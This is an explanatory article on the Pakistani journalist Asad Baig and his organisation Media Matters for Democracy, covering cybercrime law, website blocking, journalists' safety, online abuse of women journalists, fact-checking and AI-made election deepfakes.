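# Asad Baig and Media Matters for Democracy: journalism, digital rights and AI in Pakistan

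## Who is Asad Baig, and how did he come to found Media Matters for Democracy?

Asad Baig is a Pakistani journalist based in Islamabad and the founder and executive director of Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD). The non-profit trains journalists, campaigns on media and internet law, and publishes research and reporting on both. Baig trained as a computer engineer and worked in television before moving into the non-profit sector. He also heads the Media Lab, an incubator for digital media start-ups, has edited the news site Digital Rights Monitor, and writes columns for the English-language newspapers Dawn and The News on Sunday. Many of his recent columns are about artificial intelligence.

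### Television, the internet and their regulators

In 2000 Pakistan had a single, state-owned television channel. After reforms in 2002 opened broadcasting to private owners, satellite and cable channels and FM stations multiplied. A decade later, Dawn credited them with bringing more information to more people and getting city dwellers into the habit of following the news, but asked whether access had become any more even or diverse.

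The growth also put journalists in danger. By 2011 the country had more than 70 private electronic news organisations, according to *How to Protect Journalists in Pakistan*, an Open Society Foundations article prompted by the murder that year of the investigative reporter Saleem Shahzad. The article reported that 76 Pakistani journalists had lost their lives in the previous ten years. It also described channels sending young reporters and camera operators into conflict areas without training or equipment, where they took risks to be first on the scene. Donors and non-profits respond to such problems with what they call media development, which means training, research, legal advocacy and support for new outlets, aimed at journalism as a whole.

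The Pakistan Electronic Media Regulatory Authority (PEMRA) licenses private broadcasters and enforces rules on what they air. Cable operators and courts can also affect what viewers see, as two incidents from the spring of 2018 show. *Violence, Journalism and Elections* (Mughal and Nizamani, 2018), a report that MMfD published just before that year's general election, recorded that cable operators had taken the Geo network's channels off the air in parts of several large cities, reportedly illegally, and that PEMRA ordered them to restore the channels within 24 hours. About two weeks later, the Lahore High Court told PEMRA to keep "anti-judiciary" remarks by the former prime minister Nawaz Sharif off television, and Geo and several other channels muted parts of his next speech.

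The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) regulates phone networks and the internet, and can order content or services to be blocked. Mughal and Nizamani's report also covers Haalhawal, an Urdu news site launched in Quetta two years before the PTA reportedly blocked it in May 2018. Readers who visited the site found a notice saying that the content was prohibited for viewing from within Pakistan.

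Much of the PTA's power over online content comes from the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA), Pakistan's main law on online offences. On the day the National Assembly gave the bill final approval, MMfD criticised it in a joint statement with the Pakistani rights group Bytes for All and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of internet-rights groups. They objected that the law let the PTA manage content without oversight, and that some sections let investigators acquire and copy citizens' data without a warrant. They also criticised its sections on defamation, real-time surveillance and sharing data with other countries. The government had defended the bill throughout as a security measure. Parliament amended the act in 2025.

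### From Geo News to the Open Society Foundations

Nearly everything publicly known about Baig's working life before Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD) comes from the biography on the organisation's own website. It describes him as a computer engineer and coder by education who started at Geo News in 2004. Television interested him at first "as a technological wonder", and only later for its influence in a democracy. For nearly a decade he produced shows, news and outdoor broadcasts for two of the country's biggest news channels, of which the biography names only Geo. He then moved to the Open Society Foundations (OSF), the grant-making network founded by the financier George Soros, where he set up the Pakistan media programme and ran it for four years. In that job he worked on national campaigns on media freedom, ethics, digital rights and internet governance, roughly the subjects MMfD works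 on now.

These periods are too long for Baig to have held the two jobs one after the other before founding MMfD. Nearly a decade in television from 2004 would finish around 2013, and four years at OSF after that would run to about 2017. But MMfD dates its founding to December 2014, and Baig was speaking as its executive director by April 2016. If his four years at OSF ended in December 2014, they would have begun around the end of 2010, which leaves six or seven years for television. Either the two jobs overlapped, or the biography's figures are rounded up, or Baig stayed at OSF for a while after MMfD was founded. The last is quite possible, since MMfD's staff worked unpaid in its early period, but it is a guess. The biography gives no end date for any of his jobs.

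Outside sources show that OSF was active on Pakistani media at roughly the time Baig describes. In 2011 Absar Alam, country director of its local foundation, led a session at an Islamabad conference on journalists' safety. In March 2013 OSF helped organise another conference on the subject with UNESCO and two media organisations, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *From Islamabad to Hyderabad, journalist safety at issue* (2013). *Foundation Open Society Institute–Pakistan*, on the development-sector site Devex, lists media among the local foundation's key areas, though education took the largest share of its effort. None of these sources mentions Baig, so they make his account plausible but don't confirm it.

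The notes under his newspaper columns don't independently confirm his biography, because contributors usually supply such notes themselves. The one in Dawn's *Stories by Asad Baig* calls him a "journalist, techie, media strategist", exactly as the MMfD biography does. The evidence for his engineering education, his start at Geo in 2004, his decade in television and his four years at OSF therefore all comes from what his own organisation has published.

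### The founding of MMfD

In a one-sentence account of its origins, Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD) says that a group of journalists "geared towards media development and digital rights" founded it in December 2014. The date again comes from the organisation itself, but documents confirm that MMfD was active by 16 April 2015, when it issued a statement with Bytes for All about a leaked draft of the cybercrime bill that became PECA.

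That statement, Media Matters for Democracy's *MMFD issues statement on proposed Prevention of Electronic Crimes Bill 2015* (2015), indicates what the new group cared about. The government had drafted the bill in reaction to the attack on a school in Peshawar in December 2014, the month MMfD was founded. MMfD and Bytes for All complained that the government had drafted it in complete secrecy. Under the draft, a child over seven could be liable unless the child proved a lack of maturity. Section 34 would let any officer of the designated authority rule on whether content was lawful, using loose tests such as "decency" and "morality". The two groups said they wanted a law against cybercrime but objected to this one, and asked for the draft to be opened to public review.

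In December 2015 Human Rights Watch (2015) published a joint statement on the bill, and the name "Media Matters" appears again among the signatories, alongside much older organisations such as ARTICLE 19 and the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan. Media Matters for Democracy's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes Bill 2016* (2016), a joint statement dated 14 April 2016, lists Baig as executive director. By then the National Assembly had first passed the bill, with 30 of its 342 members present by one activist's count. In the statement, Baig objected that section 34 would have a designated officer interpret Article 19 of Pakistan's constitution, which protects free expression and names the grounds for restricting it. He thought only the higher courts should interpret that article.

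An APC profile from June 2021 says MMfD has worked on media building since 2016, but these dates show that is at least eight months too late.

Sources differ on who founded MMfD. Baig's biography and the notes under his columns call him "the founder". But Sadaf Khan, also a journalist, signed the foreword to Mughal and Nizamani's report in July 2018 as "Co Founder / Director", and used the same titles in February 2019 in a review of the previous year's events by Media Matters for Democracy (2019). APC interviewed Khan for its 2021 profile, which describes MMfD as "led by journalist Sadaf Khan" and doesn't mention Baig. The simplest reading is that Baig and Khan started MMfD with other journalists, whom its account doesn't name, and that Baig became executive director. Baig can fairly be called a founder, but probably not the sole founder.

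### Aims, structure and money

Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD) is a not-for-profit. Its entry in the member directory of the Global Forum for Media Development lists Pakistan as its country of registration and includes legal aid and public-interest litigation among its activities, alongside the more usual research, advocacy and training. It has a board and a staff of journalists, activists, technologists, designers, researchers and lawyers. MMfD also employs its own reporters, who cover digital rights and use right-to-information requests to build data stories, partly to show other journalists how to do it. Its programmes range from a digital safety helpdesk to a fact-checking service, and all of them are supposed to give particular attention to women's place in the media and online.

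Baig described the purpose more simply in an interview with the Pakistani marketing magazine Synergyzer, given before the elections then expected in 2023. He said MMfD's two main objectives were to defend free speech through advocacy and to run campaigns that teach people to handle media and information critically. He blamed poor gatekeeping in newsrooms on employers, who were cutting costs and spending nothing on training. Most journalists told MMfD when they first met that they hadn't known about digital fact-checking. MMfD began by training individuals but found that one trained person could not change how a newsroom worked. It switched to teaching whole newsrooms on their own premises, with courses built around their own policies.

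In the same interview he explained why a group that spent its early years fighting government bills also worries about technology companies. A Pakistani can challenge a state restriction in court or before a tribunal, he said, but someone whose post disappears from a Meta or Google platform mostly gets a reply from a chatbot. He thought control by companies was more dangerous than control by the state. That is a strong claim in a country where, by Mughal and Nizamani's count, journalists and news outlets suffered 28 attacks, arrests, blocks and other violations in the three months before the 2018 election. But he was comparing the means of redress, which do differ, at least on paper.

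The available accounts cover only some of MMfD's funding. Khan told APC that a grant from the network paid for the launch of Digital Rights Monitor, and that its grants in general "helped us get off the ground"; before them, MMfD had worked on a voluntary basis. Sida, the Swedish government's development agency, supports the grant scheme. Khan added that APC had never interfered in editorial matters, which she feared a state-based funder might do. She was speaking to APC's own publication, so her statement is limited evidence. UNESCO's International Programme for the Development of Communication supported a later fellowship for 12 journalists, which MMfD and Pakistan's National Commission for Human Rights announced in May 2025, according to Dawn's *Fellowship announced for journalists on digital rights, gender inclusion*. Digital Rights Monitor reported that the mobile operator Jazz has been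 MMfD's partner in a training course on AI for journalists, but Jazz may not have funded it. None of these accounts gives MMfD's overall budget or shows how far it depends on foreign donors.

### The Media Lab, Digital Rights Monitor and the columns

MMfD launched the Media Lab in Islamabad in February 2019. Naeem (2019), in *The Media Lab, Pakistan’s first digital media startup incubator and accelerator launched*, reported that the lab would serve media start-ups as both an incubator, which gives new companies space, equipment and training, and an accelerator, which adds mentors and introductions to investors. It would also offer help with business models and "potential seed funding". Baig, introduced as the lab's founder, said he wanted small producers in Pakistan to be able to earn money from digital content. Khan was again the co-founder.

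The guests included the Swedish ambassador and the information minister, Fawad Chaudhry, who told them that the media industry's crisis was about technology, not the economy. But when MMfD invited applications for a Media Lab fellowship in 2021, it named "existential financial challenges" as the worst problem facing regional and community outlets. The programme offered ten of them expert advice, technical training and up to 400,000 rupees each. Baig's author notes describe the lab as the country's "first and only" incubator of its kind, a claim that comes from him and MMfD. He was still MMfD's chief executive in May 2024, when he led a workshop on digital skills in Sri Lanka.

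Digital Rights Monitor is MMfD's news site on internet policy and digital rights. It publishes original reporting and collects laws and research for other journalists to use, as part of MMfD's wider effort to improve newsroom coverage of the subject. APC, which paid for the site's launch, described it in 2021 as the first and only one in the country to cover internet rights from a journalist's point of view. The site was running by the autumn of 2017, and Baig's early pieces for it include a report of 2 October 2017 on the suspension of mobile and internet services in several cities for the religious observance of Ashura, and a scornful comment on the PML-N for indirectly criticising PECA, the law its own government had passed. In 2018 he wrote about a website that claimed to hold a national database of mobile phone numbers and their owners' personal data. The News calls him the site's editor,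 while Digital Rights Monitor gives Khan the title of managing editor. The two may have shared the work or held the posts at different times.

As a columnist, Baig wrote first and most often about regulation. In The News on Sunday, he argues that criminalising misinformation has failed across the world, that platform bans widen the digital divide, and that PEMRA showed how little it understood the internet when it proposed a licence fee for digital content. His Dawn author page lists fifteen columns, from "Censorship and disinformation" in April 2024, the only one from that year, to "Pakistan's AI checklist" in June 2026. The rest cover AI more than any other subject, along with cryptocurrency, online trading schemes, Indian television's coverage of Pakistan and the power of Meta.

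## What has the organisation done for journalists' safety and freedom of expression?

Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD) gives journalists practical help with their safety and keeps records of attacks on them. It also publishes research and statements on freedom of expression. Baig has twice gone to court in his own name over the blocking of online content.

### Safety services and the 2018 election report

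The initiatives listed on Media Matters for Democracy's website include a digital safety helpdesk for journalists anywhere in Pakistan and an online service that offers them mental health counselling. The website also has a link for reporting an incident. The list does not include usage figures, so it is hard to say how much difference the services make.

In 2024 Media Matters for Democracy advertised a three-day safety course in Islamabad for mid-career journalists. It called the course "holistic", trainers' term for teaching physical and digital safety together. A separate programme, Tech for Journalists, covered encryption and VPNs, which hide a user's location and can get round blocks.

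*Acts of Intimidation*, a 2018 report on Pakistan by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), describes MMfD alongside several other groups that do similar work. They include the Pakistan Press Foundation, founded in 1967, and Freedom Network, whose "safety hubs" in five cities record attacks and help threatened journalists to move.

MMfD's own recording of attacks is easiest to judge from Mughal and Nizamani's report on the run-up to the July 2018 general election. They collected cases that news outlets, unions or journalists had already made public between 1 April and 30 June. Of the 28 cases, nine fell in April, 11 in May and eight in June. Eleven were physical attacks, five were censorship, five were harassment or intimidation, and three were bans or blocks. The other four were two abductions, an arrest and a legal action.

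In one case, a television reporter in Balochistan said a provincial minister was behind a beating he had received for writing about corruption. In Lahore, unknown people stopped the columnist Gul Bukhari's car on its way to a studio and abducted her. Copies of Dawn reportedly disappeared from parts of Balochistan after it ran a controversial statement by Nawaz Sharif.

In the foreword, Sadaf Khan wrote that the report would document the situation, not analyse it. The report relied on desk research, so it misses any attack that nobody made public. Its timeline includes a burglary at a journalist's home and the blocking of a political party's website, neither of which is clearly an attack on journalism. The regional percentages add up to nearly 102, and Punjab's 37.5% would be ten and a half cases.

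Khan also wrote that the scale of the threats was increasing, but the count of 28 cases in three months, or about nine a month, can't show that. Mughal and Nizamani cite Freedom Network's figure of more than 150 cases in the previous 11 months, or about 14 a month. The two organisations probably counted different things, so the lower monthly rate doesn't show a fall either.

MMfD's own figure for the full year is a better comparison. In *Pakistan State of Media and Digital Freedoms Report in 2018*, Rana, Raza and Naeem (2019) recorded at least 51 incidents, five of them murders. If both reports counted incidents the same way, more than half of the year's incidents fell in the three months that the election report covers. But MMfD may have looked harder for incidents in those months. Rana and colleagues also report that many of the journalists killed or injured that year had been covering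 local civic issues and were threatened by local criminals or municipal leaders.

### Women journalists

On 1 November 2019 MMfD published *Hostile Bytes*, a study of online violence against women journalists by its programmes manager, Hija Kamran. The study drew on a survey of 110 women journalists from different parts of the country and in-depth interviews with prominent journalists. Digital Rights Monitor's *95% women journalists say online violence has an impact on professional choices* (2019) reports that 95% of respondents said online violence affected their professional choices, and 77% censored themselves to counter it. Three in ten had suffered serious crimes such as blackmail or incitement to violence against them. Those who had reported abuse were dissatisfied with the response from both the platforms and the police.

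Digital Rights Monitor's article doesn't explain how MMfD found the 110 women. With a random sample, the 77% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. But women who had suffered abuse had more reason to respond, so the percentages describe only these respondents. Digital Rights Monitor nevertheless wrote that all female journalists in the country face some type of online violence, and Dawn's *95pc women journalists say online violence impacts their work* (2019) applied the 95% to all the country's women journalists. The survey does show that about 85 working journalists said they held back because of abuse.

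A more recent international survey found a lower rate, with 45% of women journalists and media workers censoring themselves on social media in 2025 (UN Women, 2026). Self-censorship may be more common in Pakistan than average, but the two surveys asked different groups different questions.

The women Kamran interviewed said it had helped to talk to colleagues who had faced the same kind of attack. MMfD supports an alliance of more than 120 women in media where such conversations could take place. Women journalists also face obstacles besides online abuse. Research that MMfD published in January 2023 found that only 3% of them had reached leadership positions.

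### Who counts as a journalist?

A 2017 draft bill on journalists' safety proposed compensation for the families of murdered journalists, a special prosecutor, and a wider legal definition of a journalist. Baig told CPJ he was uncomfortable with the government deciding who is a journalist, and said any special protection "should be based on the idea of free expression and free media". Members of journalists' unions shared his worry and added that the prosecutor would have no power to compel investigations. Dawn's editor, Zaffar Abbas, saw the draft as a sign that politicians of all parties recognised the problem, but said it did not address cases where officials or security agencies were accused.

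Baig's position has a drawback, because a law that offers journalists compensation or a special prosecutor needs some way of deciding who qualifies. Protecting everyone's expression equally would avoid this problem, but journalists would lose the special help.

Pakistan and its province of Sindh each passed a law to protect journalists in 2021. So far the main problem has been enforcement. Rehmat and Khattak (2026), in *Regulatory Repression of Freedom of Expression*, a report for Freedom Network, call the implementation of both laws "woefully inadequate". By their count, more than 190 journalists were killed between 2000 and 2025, and courts convicted anyone in only two cases. They report no murder convictions since the two laws passed.

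### Blocked websites and network shutdowns

On 25 November 2017, the authorities moved against a religious party's sit-in at Faizabad, in Islamabad, and blocked Facebook, Twitter and 22 news websites for more than 30 hours. MMfD used the right-to-information law to ask the PTA for a copy of the government's order. The lawyer Umer Gilani followed this with a legal notice in December, as reported in *Advocate Umer Gilani on behalf of Media Matters for Democracy legally challenges* (Raza, 2017). The PTA did not answer the request or the notice. Gilani filed a petition on 8 March 2018, and the Islamabad High Court took it up five days later.

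Dunya News' *IHC takes up plea challenging Nov 25 social media blackout* named MMfD as the petitioner. But the case was titled "Asad Baig vs. the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority and the Ministry of Information and Technology", and Gilani filed it on Baig's behalf. So MMfD was not formally a party, although it had made the information request and Baig was its director. The fullest account is Baig (2018), *Islamabad High Court takes up petition filed by rights activists*, a news report under his own byline that quotes him in the third person. He said that unless a court declared the practice illegal, it would become "a popular way to blackout information".

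Justice Aamer Farooq gave the PTA and the government three weeks to justify the blocking in writing. The next hearing was scheduled for 3 July but did not take place because the court ran out of time, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Petition challenging the blocking of access to social media and news websites* (2018). It is unclear whether the court ever ruled.

The better-known ruling of that year concerned mobile phone networks, in a case brought by four Islamabad residents rather than MMfD. They had petitioned the court in 2016, also through Gilani, and on 26 February 2018 it declared such shutdowns illegal, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Islamabad High Court declares cellular network shutdown illegal* (2018). About three weeks later, the PTA and the ministry won an interim stay on appeal, as Raza (2018) reported in *Islamabad High Court allows government to suspend mobile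 phone services*. Rana and colleagues counted at least seven more suspensions that year.

The left-wing Awami Workers Party, whose website the PTA had blocked before the 2018 election, had more success in court. The PTA admitted acting on an intelligence agency's recommendation and argued that PECA let it block sites without notice or a hearing. The court disagreed and ordered the PTA to write proper rules for blocking, as Dawn reported in *PTA ordered to frame Peca rules in three months*.

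In 2020 the federal cabinet approved rules requiring social media companies to register, open offices in Islamabad, keep a data server in Pakistan, and remove content that offended religious, cultural, ethnic or national security "sensitivities". That August, Malik (2020) reported in *IHC moved against new rules for regulating social media* that Baig had petitioned against these rules too. His lawyer argued that PECA didn't give the federal government the power to make them. The internet companies' association had already warned that the rules would cripple Pakistan's digital economy.

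Besides taking legal action, MMfD called on the government in 2023 to lift restrictions on social media. In March 2024, it published a joint statement with other groups on shutdowns before and after that year's general election.

The PTA's silence in 2017 also shows why MMfD works on access to information. In January 2018 it launched a website with open data sets, guidance on right-to-information laws and tips on data journalism, as The Express Tribune's *Website launched for journalists* (2018) reported. Pakistan's right-to-information laws looked good as written, but the federal one, passed in 2017, had no information commissioners to enforce it until November 2018, so MMfD had no working federal commission to complain to when the PTA ignored its request.

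### The argument against criminalising false information

Baig accepts that false information can do serious harm. He opened a short article for Dawn with calls to voters in New Hampshire in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary. But he argued that harsh laws could "inadvertently criminalise free speech" and help governments suppress legitimate debate. He didn't think a law against fake news or a "national firewall" was a simple answer. He was more forceful in his columns for The News, arguing in one that if a law lets the government decide which news is true, the result will be an era of ever-increasing control.

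His argument against criminalising false information depends on who decides what is false. If that person answers to the government, reporting that embarrasses the government is most at risk. He also claims that criminalisation has failed across the world. That is harder to prove, because nobody can count the falsehoods a law has deterred, but his objection about who decides doesn't depend on it.

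As an alternative, he asks for "a careful balance between regulation and the preservation of free expression", which is rather vague. MMfD has been more specific. Before the 2018 election it urged Facebook and Twitter to act against misinformation, and asked the Election Commission to apply its code for political parties to their online campaigns. It also helped translate Facebook's tips on spotting false stories into Urdu. These measures and the newsroom training put the burden on companies, parties and editors, without the threat of prison. But they are slow, and some depend on the goodwill of companies that Baig distrusts.

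### The 2025 amendments to PECA

Parliament did the opposite by passing amendments to PECA, which the president signed on 29 January 2025, a week after the government introduced them. According to the bill's wording, quoted by The News, the new section 26A covers anyone who intentionally spreads information that they know or have "reason to believe" is false and likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. Dawn confirmed that the penalty in the signed law is up to three years in prison, a fine of 2 million rupees, or both. Under this wording, people can commit the offence without knowing that the information is false, if a court decides they had reason to believe it was.

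The amendments also provide for a new regulator, the Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. Under The Gazette of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), three of its nine members are the interior secretary, the chairman of PEMRA and a representative of the PTA. The federal government appoints the other six, including the chairperson, and can remove them for "inefficiency". The government can also issue binding policy directives to the regulator, and has the final say on what counts as policy.

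Anyone "aggrieved by fake and false information" can ask the authority to remove it, and the authority must issue an order within 24 hours. It can order platforms to remove content that is "against the ideology of Pakistan" or that casts aspersions on anyone, including judges and the armed forces, and it can block a whole platform that doesn't comply.

One of the appointed members must be a journalist who has registered with a press club, worked for ten years and earned a bachelor's degree. These requirements only determine who can sit on the authority, but they are close to the kind of official definition of a journalist that Baig objected to in 2018.

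How often the authorities have used PECA against journalists depends on who is counting:

| Source of the count | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Interior minister | To April 2026 | 187 cases under section 26A, against anyone |
| Freedom Network | To October 2025 | At least 30 journalists in 36 PECA proceedings |
| Information and interior ministries | 2025 | At least nine journalists prosecuted under PECA |
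| Pakistan Press Foundation | January 2025 to April 2026 | 67 criminal complaints, under any law |

The first figure comes from Digital Rights Foundation's *187 Cases Registered Under Amended PECA to Curb Digital Misinformation*, the second from Rehmat and Khattak, and the third from *Pakistan*, an article on the country-information site ecoi.net. The last is from Dawn's *‘Notices, cases, red lines and violence’ put media in a bind* (2026).

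The authorities have also used PECA to block channels. In July 2025 an Islamabad magistrate ordered YouTube channels blocked at the request of the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA). JURIST (2025), a legal news service, reported that the magistrate had held no hearing and cited no clear evidence. Days later a higher court agreed to hear challenges from two journalists, Matiullah Jan and Asad Toor.

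Arrests and convictions continued through 2026. In January a court gave the human rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha long sentences over social media remarks. In June the authorities arrested the journalist Sohrab Barkat over his coverage of protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. CPJ said the authorities had previously held Barkat for 100 days without charge (IANS, *Pakistan Arrests Journalist Over PoK Reporting*, 2026). On 18 November the NCCIA arrested Shahid Maitla, who had accused the former caretaker prime minister Anwaar-ul-Haq Kakar of corruption. His lawyer said a court had granted Maitla bail before the arrest (Prokerala, *Global press freedom groups accuse Pakistan of misusing cybercrime laws*, 2026).

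The 2025 amendments do not explain all of this. PECA already contained other speech offences, and Maitla's case looks more like a dispute over reputation than one about public panic.

### The government's case

Six days after Maitla's arrest, ministers defended their approach at an Islamabad seminar run by the Sustainable Development Policy Institute, a think tank. Representatives of Meta and TikTok took part. In a sympathetic opinion piece, *Social Media Platforms and the Post-Truth Era*, Mehtab (2026) writes that the event aimed to build an international case for platforms to comply with Pakistani law.

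The law minister, Azam Nazeer Tarar, argued that false news spreads within seconds and that nobody can undo the damage. He said the constitution protects people's dignity and reputation and allows reasonable limits on expression. Radio Pakistan's *Azam stresses balance b/w freedom of expression, access to information* (2026) also reports his claim that the reforms followed 18 months of consultation with journalists, experts and technology companies. According to Radio Pakistan's *Information Minister calls for countering misinformation* (2026), the information minister, Attaullah Tarar, said the country had about 100 million social media users and that platforms should adapt their policies to local law. The Express Tribune's *Speakers call for social media accountability, balanced regulation to curb disinformation* (2026) reported that Sharjeel Inam Memon, a minister in Sindh, went to the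 NCCIA after false videos linked him to a murder, and that the videos came down.

The harm they described is real. Rehmat and Khattak, severe critics of PECA, write that doctored and recycled footage flooded social and mainstream media during the fighting with India in May 2025. The women in MMfD's survey got little help from platforms. But removing the videos was what helped Memon, and that doesn't require a prison sentence for spreading false news.

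The claim about consultation is disputed. The Pakistan Press Foundation says the government "bulldozed" the amendments through parliament without consulting those affected. Both accounts could be partly true if officials discussed the general approach for 18 months and then allowed a week for the text.

The interior ministry also says the law doesn't apply to legitimate criticism or good-faith journalism, and that courts review every case. The offence as quoted from the bill contains no exemption for either, and a court may not review a case until long after an arrest.

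The critics' evidence also has gaps. Their totals combine different laws and kinds of complaint, and don't show how many of the accused had published something false. The government could settle part of the argument by publishing what happened in each of the 187 cases.

At the seminar, the security specialist Laurie Watkins suggested how platforms could improve the weak redress that Baig complains of. She wanted companies to appoint local representatives with real authority, take complaints in local languages, offer meaningful appeals, and regularly publish how long complaints take and how they end.

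## How did its work on false information and online abuse come to include AI?

Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD) had been working on false information for more than five years before AI became a large part of the problem. In the two weeks before the July 2018 election, it analysed more than fifty political hashtags. It found groups of real people who each ran several accounts and posted like bots to make a party's slogans trend. Television and newspapers then covered some of the trends, which made them look like public opinion. Accountability Lab Pakistan, a think tank, later described this research in a policy paper it wrote with MMfD.

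In March 2019 MMfD launched a fact-checking initiative called Sachee Khabar, or "true news" (Raza, 2019, *Fact checking initiative "Sachee Khabar" launched to counter online disinformation*). MMfD also surveyed 546 journalists about misinformation, and nine in ten said that accusations against the media had made them more careful about checking facts.

### The 2023 report on verification

MMfD published *Fact Checking and Verification* in early 2023. It reported in *MMfD’s research reveals 46.7% journalists have not received any fact-check training* that 28.6% of the journalists surveyed had access to fact-checking software. Nearly 70% checked their own stories, though the writer of a story may be the least likely to notice its errors, and 7.6% relied on an editor or sub-editor. MMfD also surveyed news consumers, of whom 64% used social media for news and 47% trusted it to be accurate.

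In *When Reality is Manufactured*, an article for the Digital Rights Foundation, Mazhar credits the report with its best-known figure, that over 75% of viral misinformation in Pakistan originates on social media. MMfD's summary doesn't include that figure, and the surveys it describes couldn't have measured it. Researchers would have to collect a sample of viral falsehoods and trace each to its first appearance, whereas a survey can only record where people came across falsehoods or where they think they come from. The 75% may be a share of survey answers that somebody later described as a share of misinformation, but that is a guess. Mazhar also writes that only one in ten journalists had verification tools in their newsrooms, which doesn't match the 28.6%, though the questions may have differed.

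An earlier MMfD poll shows how such numbers can mislead. Around the 2018 election, MMfD asked 81 people on its Facebook page whether they came across false news on Facebook or Twitter, Digital Rights Monitor reported. Both options were social media, so the poll couldn't have identified any other source.

Even a proper count would be difficult. iVerify, a fact-checking project run by the Center for Excellence in Journalism in Karachi, analysed 1,026 doubtful claims from the two years to November 2025. It found that X was among the main amplifiers, though the claims didn't necessarily begin there, and it could observe very little of what happened on WhatsApp.

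### Facter

During 2023 MMfD trained staff at seven newsrooms and, in a separate programme before the 2024 general election, 105 journalists in four cities. That December it held a two-day event in Karachi with the French embassy on collecting election disinformation from the web. MMfD called the event the first step towards a shared fact-checking tool. It launched the tool, Facter, on 2 February 2024, six days before the election.

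Facter consists of software and a team of two leads and three investigators, who monitor Facebook, X, Instagram, YouTube and other sites and choose claims to check. The software combines their findings with verified material from other news sources, according to Dawn's *Media Matters for Democracy launches collaborative fact-checking tool for newsrooms*. A newsroom without a fact-checking desk can then use the results. Yasal Munim, a programme manager at MMfD, said the aim was "pre-bunking", or warning newsrooms about a falsehood before it goes viral.

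According to Aaj English TV's *MMfD launches collaborative fact-checking tool for newsrooms*, MMfD said more than ten newsrooms were using Facter at its launch. By August 2024, 19 news organisations were using it, according to MMfD's own Digital Rights Monitor. Neither figure measures how often journalists used the tool or whether it stopped them from publishing false information.

The team first dealt with AI as a source of false information. In 2025 it documented a fake video in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to announce the loss of two fighter jets. Baig later told Mazhar that Facter also uses AI to help fact-checkers.

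Existing detection tools have gaps. A sub-editor at Geo Fact Check told Mazhar that fake audio was much harder to expose than fake video, because there was nothing to look at and often no original recording to compare it with. Ayesha Ashfaq, who chairs the media development department at the University of the Punjab, said most verification software was designed for English and worked poorly in Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto and Balochi.

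### Election deepfakes and a consenting politician

A month before the 2024 election, Baig (2024) described in *Keeping in step with AI* what generative AI could do to politics and to women. Much of the column is about deepfakes, which are videos, audio or images made or altered with AI to seem real. He cited fake videos that pro-government outlets and influencers had used in Bangladesh's election campaign, and fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested.

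Baig's hardest example was a recent AI-assisted speech by Imran Khan, the former prime minister, who was in prison and had consented to it. Baig asked, without giving an answer, whether a cloned voice may be one of the few ways for a politician who can't hold a rally to address voters, and whether leaders who use one are teaching people to accept deepfakes as credible.

Events over the following weeks gave some support to his worry. Chaudhary writes in *From manipulation to the ballot box* that Khan's party released a victory speech before the official results, with an AI voice over genuine footage of him. A misleading clip that appeared to show Khan holding a rally from prison drew over two million views on TikTok. Accountability Lab and MMfD also describe a message in a cloned voice that told his supporters to boycott the polls. People who had just heard an authorised clone had less reason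 to be suspicious of that one. However, the evidence for the message is an unpublished MMfD monitoring report, and nobody has shown that it changed votes. Khan consented to the speech, so it did him no wrong, but his consent doesn't help listeners tell which clips he approved.

### AI-made sexual images

Baig also wrote about people using fake sexual images to blackmail or defame women and girls, and about fake nude pictures of women in parliament. Such images are a form of technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which is the use of digital tools to abuse people because of their gender.

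He quoted a finding by the company Deeptrace that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. That study dates from 2019, before the image generators his column was about, so it can't show what people were making with them in 2024. Geo News' *Disinformation, hate rampant on social media during Feb 8 election* reports more recent evidence from Pakistan. The Digital Rights Foundation examined 225 posts from around the 2024 election and classed 163 of them, or 72%, as gendered disinformation, a category that isn't limited to deepfakes. The share also depends on which posts the foundation picked.

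In 2024 a sexually explicit AI video of Azma Bukhari, Punjab's information minister, spread widely, and she complained to the Federal Investigation Agency. A second deepfake showed her insulting political opponents. Fact-checkers exposed it quickly, but Mazhar reports that it had already reached millions of people. Munim said attackers use such material to keep women out of politics. MMfD had already found women journalists censoring themselves because of online abuse, and AI has made one kind of abuse much easier to produce.

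Baig suggested watermarks, which mark content as AI-made, as a partial remedy. He also noted that Google and Meta were starting to require political advertisers to disclose digitally altered content. A watermark helps if the software adds one and nobody removes it. A political party releasing an authorised speech might well cooperate, but a blackmailer won't. Watermarks also don't help much with sexual images, because the victim can suffer even when everyone knows the picture is fake, and so needs it taken down quickly.

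He also called for "comprehensive regulations". He can consistently support a narrow law against fake nude pictures while opposing the criminalisation of false information, because a court can decide that such a picture wrongs the woman in it without ruling on which political news is true. He later told Mazhar that he wanted data protection laws, openness about how algorithms make decisions, and independent oversight.

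### The disinformation economy

In August 2025 MMfD and Accountability Lab published a joint policy paper, *Disinformation Economy of Pakistan*, about the money involved in producing disinformation. This was a change of emphasis from Baig's earlier interview with Synergyzer, in which he compared misinformation to a virus and said people could only fight it "at the consumption end", by building up the public's immunity.

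Some of the money comes from advertisers who may not know what they are funding. Platforms' algorithms favour posts that hold attention, such as those that provoke anger or fear. Automated systems place advertisements beside these posts, which earn money for both the platform and the creator. A false story costs almost nothing to make, so it can easily be more profitable than a checked one, and AI reduces the cost further. Producers of false stories include clickbait farms, with their own writers, designers and search specialists, and mid-sized YouTube channels that copy one another's falsehoods. The two organisations add that struggling news outlets sometimes publish misleading stories for the money too.

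Other falsehoods are commissioned by state actors, companies and political donors, who hire public relations firms, marketing agencies and consultancies to smear critics or make a politician look popular. The clients can deny any involvement.

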